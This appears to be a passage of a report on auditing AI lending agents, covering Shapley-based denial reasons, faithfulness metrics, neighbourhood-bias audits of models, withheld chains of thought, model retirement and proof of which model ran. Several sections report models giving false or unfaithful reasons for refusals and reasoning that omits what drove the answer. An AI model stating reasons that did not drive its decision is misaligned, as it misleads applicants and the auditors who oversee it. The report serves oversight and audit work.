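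The formula measures the effect of switching factor 1 with factor 2 set to each applicant's value in turn, then averages the two results. With more factors, the method averages over every order in which they could be switched. This is a form of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. The contributions always add up to the total difference in score, and the factors with the largest contributions become the principal reasons.

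Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed this procedure to see whether it suits denial notices, and found a case where it gives unhelpful reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's score by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The formula gives credit history ½ × {[4 − 0] + [0 − 0]} = 2, and card use gets the same.

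| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in score if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If she needed to lower her score by 3.5 to qualify, she could do so by reducing her card use, but not by correcting either listed factor alone. If the credit bureau had misreported her card use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

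Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would give neither factor any weight. If the penalty is 4, the Shapley method again gives each factor 2. A Shapley contribution of 2 can therefore mean that correcting the factor alone would lower the score by 4 or not at all.

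Here the lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, the most that the official interpretation of Regulation B recommends. With a longer list of weaknesses, it would have to choose. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule for choosing, but they conclude that a lender using the Shapley method must justify dividing joint effects among factors when the notice is supposed to help applicants find errors and improve their records.

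The choice of reference applicant also matters. Nair and colleagues say any approved applicant will work, including a typical one or the closest point at which the declined applicant would have passed. Their example uses a strong profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for an applicant close to the passing score, because applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short of the lender's standard rather than how they differ from an excellent borrower.

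Even when all the reference applicants scored close to the passing mark, the choice among them can change the main reason for a denial. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and card use of 53%. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo method.) Her main weakness was the delinquency when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. It was her card use when she was compared with those whose payment histories were more like hers and whose card use averaged 27%, although her record and the model were unchanged. A lender should therefore set and record its method of choosing reference applicants in advance. Otherwise, it could pick the comparison that produces the most convenient reason.

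A lender could apply the same formula to an agent by using the refusal rate over repeated runs as the score. Testing two factors would require four versions of the file, or 80 runs at 20 per version. But the estimates would be rough, and a refusal rate cannot exceed 100%. If an applicant has several serious weaknesses, the agent might refuse the application in every run even after one weakness improves greatly, whereas a conventional model's score would usually change.

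### Accepted measures that disagree

Interactions between factors cause the same difficulty for measures of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case with four factors and three explanations of a single score. Each explanation names two factors as the most important. They judged the explanations by sufficiency, which measures what happens to the score when the model receives only the named factors, and comprehensiveness, which measures what happens when it receives everything except them. They also used infidelity, which here is the average squared difference between the importance an explanation gives each factor and the fall in the score when that factor alone is removed.

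| The explanation names | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Factors 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Factors 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The one that names factors 1 and 2 perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one factor, but it scores worst on the other two measures. Removing factor 3 alone lowers the score by only 2, and removing factor 4 alone lowers it by only 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, which is more than removing factors 1 and 2 together does.

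The case is artificial, so it doesn't show how often real explanations would produce such reversals. But a vendor could still try several measures, report the one its product does best on, and truthfully call the result an accepted test of faithfulness. A lender should choose the measure before it sees any results.

### What mortgage audits have found

Researchers have used counterfactual tests in lending mainly to look for discrimination. Agarwal and colleagues report that earlier audits stated each applicant's race outright. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues built 6,000 experimental applications from 1,000 real mortgage records, varied the race and credit score, and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. In 2025, Cook and Kazinnik tested simulated applicants who were identical except for race and found larger racial gaps than in historical lending.

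A lender is unlikely to put an applicant's race in a prompt, so Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood instead in their own November 2026 audit, described earlier. They built 8,373 pairs from applications that lenders had denied in five states. Each pair compared the original neighbourhood with a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income.

Three of the four models denied the version from the minority neighbourhood significantly more often in most combinations of state and ethnic group. The largest gap was the one reported earlier, 20.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions. In those New York neighbourhoods, it denied 20.9% of applications in each version.

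However, when Mistral denied both versions of a New York application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the version in the Hispanic neighbourhood and 2.56 for its counterpart. It chose the catch-all code "other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of their counterparts. An audit that compared only approval rates would have missed this difference, which matters because applicants learn nothing from "other" that they can correct or dispute.

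Some of the reasons had no basis in the file. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model trained further on financial material, cited credit history in 52.6% of denials in mostly Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and in 45.9% of the matched denials, although the prompt contained no credit history. A lender could catch this kind of false reason without a counterfactual test by checking whether the execution record contains any information about the stated factor.

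Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those the lenders had recorded, using this measure:

overlap = number of reasons both gave ÷ number of reasons either gave

If a lender cited debts and collateral while the model cited debts, credit history and insufficient cash, the overlap would be one shared reason out of four, or 0.25. Average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the lenders could see credit scores, savings and job histories that the prompts left out, and the reasons the lenders recorded may not have been faithful either.

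Instructions to be fair did not solve the problem. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but slightly raised Qwen2.5-7B's. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points. When told to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the models gave vaguer denial reasons for minority neighbourhoods. They cited "other" significantly more often for those neighbourhoods in 35 of 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20.

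The audit does not show how a current commercial model would behave with a full loan file. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the prompts used a chat format the models were not trained on. The prompts also gave little financial information, so the models may have relied more heavily on the neighbourhood. Listing the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage beside the applicant's income and debts may also have suggested that it was relevant. A bank's own test should use complete files and change the address without stating the minority share, which the agent may still infer. This would directly test for the different treatment that federal rules still prohibit.

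Each version ran only once. A trivial change in wording might have flipped some borderline answers, but such flips should affect both versions about equally, so they could not easily explain a consistent gap across hundreds of pairs.

### True reasons that don't help the applicant

Even an accurate reason may be poor advice. In an example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), a family applying for public housing in the United States has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies them. A language model that had the rules gave only the assets as the reason. The explanation was true, but if the family reduced their assets and reapplied, they would be refused because of the home.

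An explanation can lead to approval only if it covers every independent ground for the refusal. Arunkumar counts an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while leaving the request itself the same. This standard is generous because the explanation does not have to say which change would work.

The study tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, which covered food assistance, student aid, public housing and access to computer systems, and collected 141,750 explanations. In six of the seven rule sets, naming one correct ground was almost never enough when a request failed on two or more independent grounds.

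Five of the strongest commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave useful explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several possible reasons. Their average fell to 84% when a refusal had at least four independent reasons. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters gave useful explanations for 23% to 70% of refusals with several reasons. Asking the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for every open model that had started below 90%.

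Checking explanations for accuracy did not reliably identify the unhelpful ones. Arunkumar asked other models to rate whether the stated reasons were correct, then measured how often a useful explanation was rated higher than a useless one. The best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.62, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.97 when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work. A compliance team could improve its reviews in the same way by asking reviewers what would happen if the applicant followed the notice.

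Specific advice was even less reliable. Thirteen models wrote explanations to the person whose request was refused, and Arunkumar applied the exact changes they proposed. The request then succeeded for only 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model.

These were rules for benefits and computer access, with clear yes-or-no conditions, so the percentages may not carry over to loans. US law also requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a refusal, but not to explain how to get approved. Many lenders add advice to their letters anyway, and the invented applicant would face the same problem if her debts and card use were each enough for a refusal. Before sending a letter, the bank can make every recommended change to a copy of her file and run that copy through the agent several times. If the agent still refuses her, the letter should not suggest that those changes will be enough.

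### Should the agent or a scored model decide?

In Arunkumar's experiment, the language models explained decisions made by separate rules. A lender can do the same by having a conventional scored model make the decision and a language model only word the result. Alternatively, the language model can both make the decision and explain it.

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, provide some of the best evidence for letting the language model decide. They trained a small open model on US mortgage records to reason, then write an explanation, then give its decision. The version for loan officers matched the lenders' actual decisions 84.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. GPT-5, without special training, matched only 63.9%, less than the roughly 75% it would have scored by approving everyone.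 Newer models may do better, but a general-purpose language model is not necessarily a good underwriter.

Three experienced loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and members of the public did so in 418 of 536. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed, and Cheng and colleagues did not change the applications to check whether the stated reasons had driven the decisions. Training rewarded the model for reaching the right decision after writing an explanation, which may encourage useful explanations but doesn't guarantee faithful ones.

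The model's decisions also varied with the audience, although it was designed not to do this. A separate set of trained parameters made the tone friendlier for consumers without changing the parameters for correctness. But the reported error rates imply that the consumer version approved about 87% of applications and the officer version about 74%, so at least 13% of applicants would receive a different decision depending on which version handled their case. A lender could avoid this by generating the decision once and passing it to whatever writes the letter.

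If a scoring model makes the decision, the lender knows which factors entered the score and can calculate their contributions. Anyone with the model, the applicant's file and the reference applicant can repeat the calculation and get the same result. People may still dispute how the lender ranks factors that interact, but an auditor can inspect the ranking method without having to infer a language model's reasoning.

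The wording can still introduce errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on 100 refused applications from an old German credit dataset. For each application, the models received the applicant's details and the three most important factors behind the refusal, with their Shapley values, and wrote a letter explaining the decision. A separate model extracted the claims in each letter so that software could compare them with the original figures.

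| Model that wrote the letter | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

"Direction" means whether a factor counted for or against the applicant. Across this and three other datasets, when models got the direction wrong, they mostly cited a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusing them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods" because they fit what a reader would expect. In the German data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. The two most accurate models got the direction of such surprising factors right 80% to 94% of the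 time.

This is a serious weakness for denial notices, because a language model is most likely to "correct" a true reason when it looks odd. The errors can also be more common for some groups than others. GPT-4o mini named the most important factor correctly for 90% of the men in the German data but only 65% of the women. It tended to put the checking account first regardless of the figures, and the checking account was less often the most important factor for women. The two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups when the researchers withheld sex, age and other protected characteristics.

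These errors are much easier to catch than a false reason from an agent that made the decision. The lender has the correct factors, directions and order on file, so software can check each letter against them before it goes out. A US lender can avoid the risk by printing the reasons from a fixed template, since the law does not require a narrative. It could still use a language model to answer applicants' questions, supplying the calculated reasons in the prompt.

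For routine loans, the evidence therefore favours letting a scored model decide. In Cheng and colleagues' test, it was slightly more accurate, and its reasons are far easier to check. An agent is more useful when the decision depends on material that doesn't fit fixed fields, such as a self-employed applicant's letters and contracts. It can read these and pass verified figures to the scored model.

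However, this division of work helps only if the agent leaves the judgments to the scored model. An auditor can compare an income of $5,000 passed on by the agent with the documents. But if the agent passes on its own rating of "employment stability: low" and the scored model relies heavily on it, the denial notice may list employment stability as the principal reason, but the lender still has to find out why the agent gave that rating.

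## What a firm can require from the model's provider

A lender can run counterfactual tests without the provider's help, but the provider controls access to the chain of thought, the model version and the date the model is retired. A lender that negotiates may get more than the standard terms give every customer, but there is some useful evidence that no provider has publicly offered to sell.

### What providers return today

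OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep the raw chain of thought from customers of their standard services. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, describes a service that outputs only summaries. All three companies also return an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with later requests so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

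| Provider | Readable summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On request; the customer may first have to verify its organisation | Returned by default when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Anthropic | On request for newer models | Returned with every block of reasoning |
| Google | On request, and sometimes empty | Returned with every block of reasoning |

If a bank's agent was running a current model on its default settings when it declined the invented applicant, the bank would therefore have no readable summary.

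Anthropic uses a separate model to summarise the reasoning of the model making the decision. Its guide states that summaries preserve the key ideas but gives no accuracy figure. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers Claude models sold through Amazon, warns that the summariser's instructions may change, and this can happen while the decision-making model stays the same. A reader can easily forget that a summary is second-hand, because it can read like the model's own thoughts. In an example from OpenAI, the summary for a question about the capital of France begins, "I'm looking at a straightforward question".

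Reasoning summaries can also be missing. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff, in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, called such gaps "known and expected" for the older o3 models, particularly when a request includes tools, which a lending agent always uses.

No published test appears to compare these summaries with the text they summarise. Outsiders can't run one because they lack the text. A bank can at least test whether a summary is useful by asking a reviewer to predict, with and without the summary, how the agent would decide a changed version of the file.

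A bank should also record how much hidden reasoning the agent does. OpenAI and Google report the number of hidden reasoning tokens for each response, and Anthropic bills for them. If the agent used none when it declined the applicant, there is no chain of thought to ask for. If it used 6,000, or very roughly 4,500 words, an 80-word summary must have left out most of the text.

Asking the model to write out its hidden reasoning in its answer may not work, because Anthropic may refuse such requests on several recent models as "reasoning extraction". A firm that requires a rationale before the model acts should therefore ask for the factors behind the decision and the evidence for each, not for the hidden reasoning.

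Some customers may once have been able to get the full text of a model's reasoning. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed it from Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact the sales team, and AWS referred its customers to their account teams. It is unclear whether either route is open for current models, but asking would do a bank no harm.

### Why providers withhold the text

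When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It argued that the text is useful for monitoring only if the model has not been trained on what the text should contain, and it did not want to show users unfiltered text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives only safety as the reason. OpenAI also describes some of its restrictions on reusing encrypted reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output.

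The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the monitoring argument in its January 2026 brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which has the same title as the 2025 position paper. The Forum declines to recommend that developers publish chains of thought, because public scrutiny could push them to train models to write reasoning that looks good. That would make the reasoning less informative for everyone, including the developer.

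Critics objected from the start that customers need to see how a model handled their requests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the o1 policy a step backwards for this reason. DeepSeek weakened the commercial argument in January 2025 by releasing R1, a strong reasoning model with a fully visible chain of thought.

These reasons for withholding chains of thought are also much weaker against a bank than against the public. An auditor might need the reasoning behind 500 loan refusals, far less text than a rival would need to train a model, and could read it under a confidentiality agreement. The concern about pressure on providers is harder to dismiss. If their customers began losing lawsuits over embarrassing passages in chains of thought, providers would have a commercial reason to train those passages away, leaving auditors with respectable but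 uninformative text.

### What the rules on outside suppliers let a bank seek

In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on managing third-party relationships. It is not binding, but it lists terms a bank can raise in negotiations. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain terms in contracts for digital services. Its strongest requirements cover "critical or important functions", which would probably include credit decisions at a lender that could not operate without its agent.

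| Subject | Terms a US bank may seek | Terms DORA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Timely and accurate information for monitoring the supplier and complying with the law | Access to the bank's data, their return at the end, and help with incidents |
| Audit | Independent audit reports and a right to carry out audits | For critical functions, access, inspection and audit by the bank and its supervisor |
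| Changes | Notice of significant changes to the supplier's business or operations | For critical functions, notice of developments that could materially affect the service |
| Subcontractors | Notice of their use, or limits on it | Whether the supplier may subcontract critical functions, and on what conditions |
| Exit | Rights to terminate, recover data and move to another supplier | Rights to terminate; for critical functions, an adequate transition period |

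Neither text mentions chains of thought. A US bank could argue that it needs the reasoning behind a refusal to comply with Regulation B, but a provider could reply that the law requires accurate reasons, not a transcript. A right to audit may also be less useful than it seems. The independent reports suppliers usually offer cover matters such as security and access controls, and even an excellent one would not help a lender establish why its agent declined an applicant. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if a full audit would affect the supplier's other customers, which will often be true of a shared model.

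The exit terms cover a bank leaving its supplier. With AI models, the more common problem is that the supplier withdraws a model while the bank is still a customer.

The US agencies recognised that some banks have little bargaining power. They suggest that such a bank assess the risks of going without the terms it cannot get and, if those risks are unacceptable, consider another supplier or doing the work in-house. Banks may also gain an advantage by negotiating as a group. For a small lender, this is probably the most realistic way to get more than standard terms, perhaps through a trade association or the company that supplies its lending software. Examiners may also take an interest, since Morrison Foerster report that the OCC's framework includes where a system comes from among the factors for classifying its risk.

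### Fixed versions and retirement dates

If the contract fixes the model's version, an auditor can establish that a replay used the same model as the original decision. OpenAI and Anthropic offer fixed versions for a limited time, through dated model names with published shutdown dates. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for any model if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*).

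US lenders must keep records of a refused consumer credit application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, and recent models have rarely stayed available that long. The table assumes the most favourable case, in which a lender used each model on the date in its name and notified the applicant the same day.

| Model | Date in its name | Shutdown | Lender must keep records until | Time without replay |
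|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 May 2027 | 5 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 7 September 2027 | 9 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 29 October 2027 | 11 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 13 December 2027 | 8 months |

The later in a model's life a lender refuses an applicant, the less time it has to replay the case. If a lender using Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an applicant on 20 November 2026, it had ten days to replay the case through Anthropic, but it must keep the records until 20 December 2028. An older model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, is due to stay available for 29 months, so a lender could replay refusals from the model's first four months throughout the retention period.

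Choosing a new model helps, but the provider may still retire it before the lender's duty to keep records ends. Anthropic has committed not to retire Claude Opus 5.5 before 22 September 2027. If a lender refuses an application on 5 December 2026, it must keep the records until 5 January 2029, more than 15 months after Anthropic's commitment ends. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a dispute could arise even later.

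Google has sometimes replaced a model without changing the name customers use. According to its developer log, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and from 8 October answered requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in the log on the day it took effect. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. That is nine weeks after Argon's general release and two weeks after the announcement.

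For an audit, this is worse than a shutdown. A bank that replayed the invented applicant's case under the old model name might get an approval from a different model and conclude that its agent was inconsistent. On Google's cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error instead, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, so the bank would at least know that it can no longer run the replay.

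A large bank might be able to extend a model's life. OpenAI says developers can sometimes buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models available again some day. That commitment does not give customers a right to use those models, but a contract could add a limited one, such as access for 30 days a year to replay disputed cases.

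A small lender should assume that it will lose access to the model and test it before then, ideally when the agent makes each decision and otherwise during the notice period. Running the original file and three changed versions 20 times each takes 80 runs per refusal, so a sample of 500 refusals takes 40,000 runs, or about 670 a day over 60 days. The lender should also keep its test files and instructions on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts and its testing tool to shut down on 30 November 2026.

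The same model may stay available longer on one platform than on another. According to Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and one of the Google Cloud services that sell Claude set their own retirement dates, so a lender can compare platforms before choosing one.

### Releasing the reasoning on legal demand

A lender could ask the provider to release the full chain of thought for a particular decision when a court or regulator requires it. An auditor could then check whether it contradicts the denial notice. If the notice to the invented applicant cites her debts but the chain of thought discusses only her card use, the lender would need to explain the discrepancy. If the two agree, that only modestly supports the notice, since the chain of thought may itself be unfaithful.

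Such a term normally raises the question of how long the provider keeps the text. Unless the contract promises it, a lender can't count on the provider keeping the text for 25 months. Many banks also ask providers to store nothing, for privacy reasons, and the provider then has nothing to release.

A bank could perhaps get around this by storing the encrypted blocks with its execution records, while the provider keeps only the means to decrypt them. Anthropic describes its block as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which its servers decrypt when the customer sends it back. Claude Opus 5.5 can read blocks from several earlier models, so decryption does not seem to depend on the original model still running.

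No provider is known to offer to decrypt an agent's reasoning blocks, and a court's power to order this is untested. But even a small lender can keep the encrypted blocks, and it may have to. The retention rule covers recorded information "used in evaluating the application", which arguably includes an encrypted copy of the agent's reasoning even though the lender can't read it. A lender that discards the blocks also loses any chance of having them decrypted later.

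### Change logs and incident reports

If an agent's refusal rate jumps from 20% to 26% in a week, an auditor will want to know whether the applicants changed or the model did. A complete change log from the provider would list new model versions and changes to the serving software, the summariser and the safety filters. All three providers publish release notes, but these mainly cover new products and retirements, so a customer would have to negotiate for the rest.

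A firm can require incident reports, because a fault can alter a model's answers without any planned change. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had degraded Claude's responses over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A lender using the model that day would have seen the same model name as usual. Anthropic published the report voluntarily, after the event and for the general public. A contract could also require the provider to notify the lender promptly and identify which of its requests were affected, so that the lender could review any refusals based on them.

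A small lender can watch for changes in the model itself by running the same set of invented, borderline loan applications every week. With 200 runs a week and a refusal rate near 50%, the rate would have to move by about 10 percentage points between two weeks to stand out from chance. Detecting smaller shifts takes more runs or several weeks of data. OpenAI includes shutdown dates in the list of models that a customer's software can query, so a daily automatic check is enough to catch planned retirements.

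### Monitorability results and rights to test

The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends that developers run standard tests of monitorability once these exist and report the results with each model, where appropriate. Disclosure so far is uneven, although OpenAI and Google have both acknowledged that recent models became harder to monitor. An auditor could use such results to judge whether a model's chain of thought is worth seeking. If the model scored poorly, a lender would do better to use its limited bargaining power on something other than access to the text. An auditor could learn little about a particular refusal from a good score, because the score is an average over the developer's own tasks, which are unlikely to include loan files.

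Any customer can test its own agent through the ordinary service, and OpenAI and Anthropic encourage customers to do so before changing models. A lender needs special permission only for tests that require access to the withheld text or the model's activations.

One such test would check the summaries without disclosing the chains of thought. The lender would supply 200 loan files, and an independent assessor working at the provider would compare each chain of thought with its summary and report only how many summaries left out or misstated a principal factor. If none did, the lender could say with 95% confidence that the rate on similar files was below about 1.5%. No provider is known to offer this test, but it would address the objection about copying, and a group of lenders could share the cost. A lender that can't get this test should treat summaries as leads to investigate and base its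 notices on its own counterfactual tests.

### Running an open-weight model in-house

A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own machines gets most of these terms without negotiating. It can read and store every chain of thought, examine the model's activations, and keep the same version for as long as it wants, since nobody can retire a copy it already holds. To replay a decision exactly, it must also keep the serving software and settings unchanged, and preferably the type of hardware, because any of these can change the answer. The lender should also check the model's licence.

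Reading the chain of thought can be very useful. In Young's tests of open-weight models, it often contained traces of a planted hint that were missing from the answer. But it also often left out a hint that had changed the answer, so a lender with the complete text would still not know whether it was a true account of the model's reasoning.

Open-weight models are also usually weaker than the best hosted ones, and the small ones that a small lender could run most easily are much weaker. In Arunkumar's study, small open models gave useful explanations of refusals far less often than the strongest commercial models did. Larger open models narrow the difference but cost more to run. At one byte per parameter, a model with 685 billion parameters needs 685 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, so it requires a server with several specialised chips. A model with 8 billion parameters needs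 8 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card.

A lender that runs an open-weight model itself takes on work that a provider would otherwise do, such as securing the servers, filtering harmful output and testing each software update. Its validators can inspect the weights but usually not the training data, and inspecting the weights does not explain the agent's decisions, so the lender still has to validate the agent by its behaviour. If a scored model makes the lending decision and the language model only reads documents, a small open-weight model may well be good enough, because the lender can check the figures it extracts. If the agent makes the decision, weaker judgment is a serious drawback even with a more complete record, because it would harm applicants as well as the lender.

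As a middle course, a lender can rent computing power from a cloud company and run an open-weight model there. The lender then controls which version it uses without buying hardware. It loses some of that control if it buys access to an open-weight model that another company has installed, because that company may have compressed or altered the model.

### Proving which model ran

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and to the original weights, then used a statistical test to compare the answers. Of the 31 services, 11 gave answers with a different distribution from the original's. A lender can use the same approach for an open-weight model because it can download the original. For a closed model, it can only compare new answers with those it received earlier under the same model name, and a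 match would not rule out a small change.

Such tests apply to a service in general, but a lender needs evidence from the specific run to prove that a stated model produced a particular refusal. Cryptographers can prove mathematically that a model with specific weights performed a calculation, without revealing those weights. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to do this for a 13-billion-parameter model, far too slow for an agent that calls a much larger model many times per application. Secure hardware is more practical. Some servers can sign a statement identifying the software they loaded. If the statement includes a hash of the weights, a lender renting such a server can show an auditor which open-weight model was running. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to offer customers either kind of proof for their closed models.

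The encrypted reasoning blocks from closed models provide a weaker check. On its newest models, Anthropic tests whether the instructions, tools and messages before a block have changed since the model produced it, and can reject the request if they have. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops the reasoning if someone has edited the earlier content, and reports why. An auditor could therefore send a stored case back to the provider. If the provider accepts the reasoning, that is some evidence that the bank has not rewritten the credit file its agent read.

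The companies did not design these checks for audits. The checks cover only what came before the last block of reasoning, so the refusal itself could still have been altered. On OpenAI's service, deleting a whole item does not by itself trigger the check, so a missing tool result might go unnoticed. Several Claude models can read one another's blocks, so acceptance does not identify the exact model. The check also stops working once no available model can read the block, so a lender that uses it should run it soon after the decision and store the provider's response.
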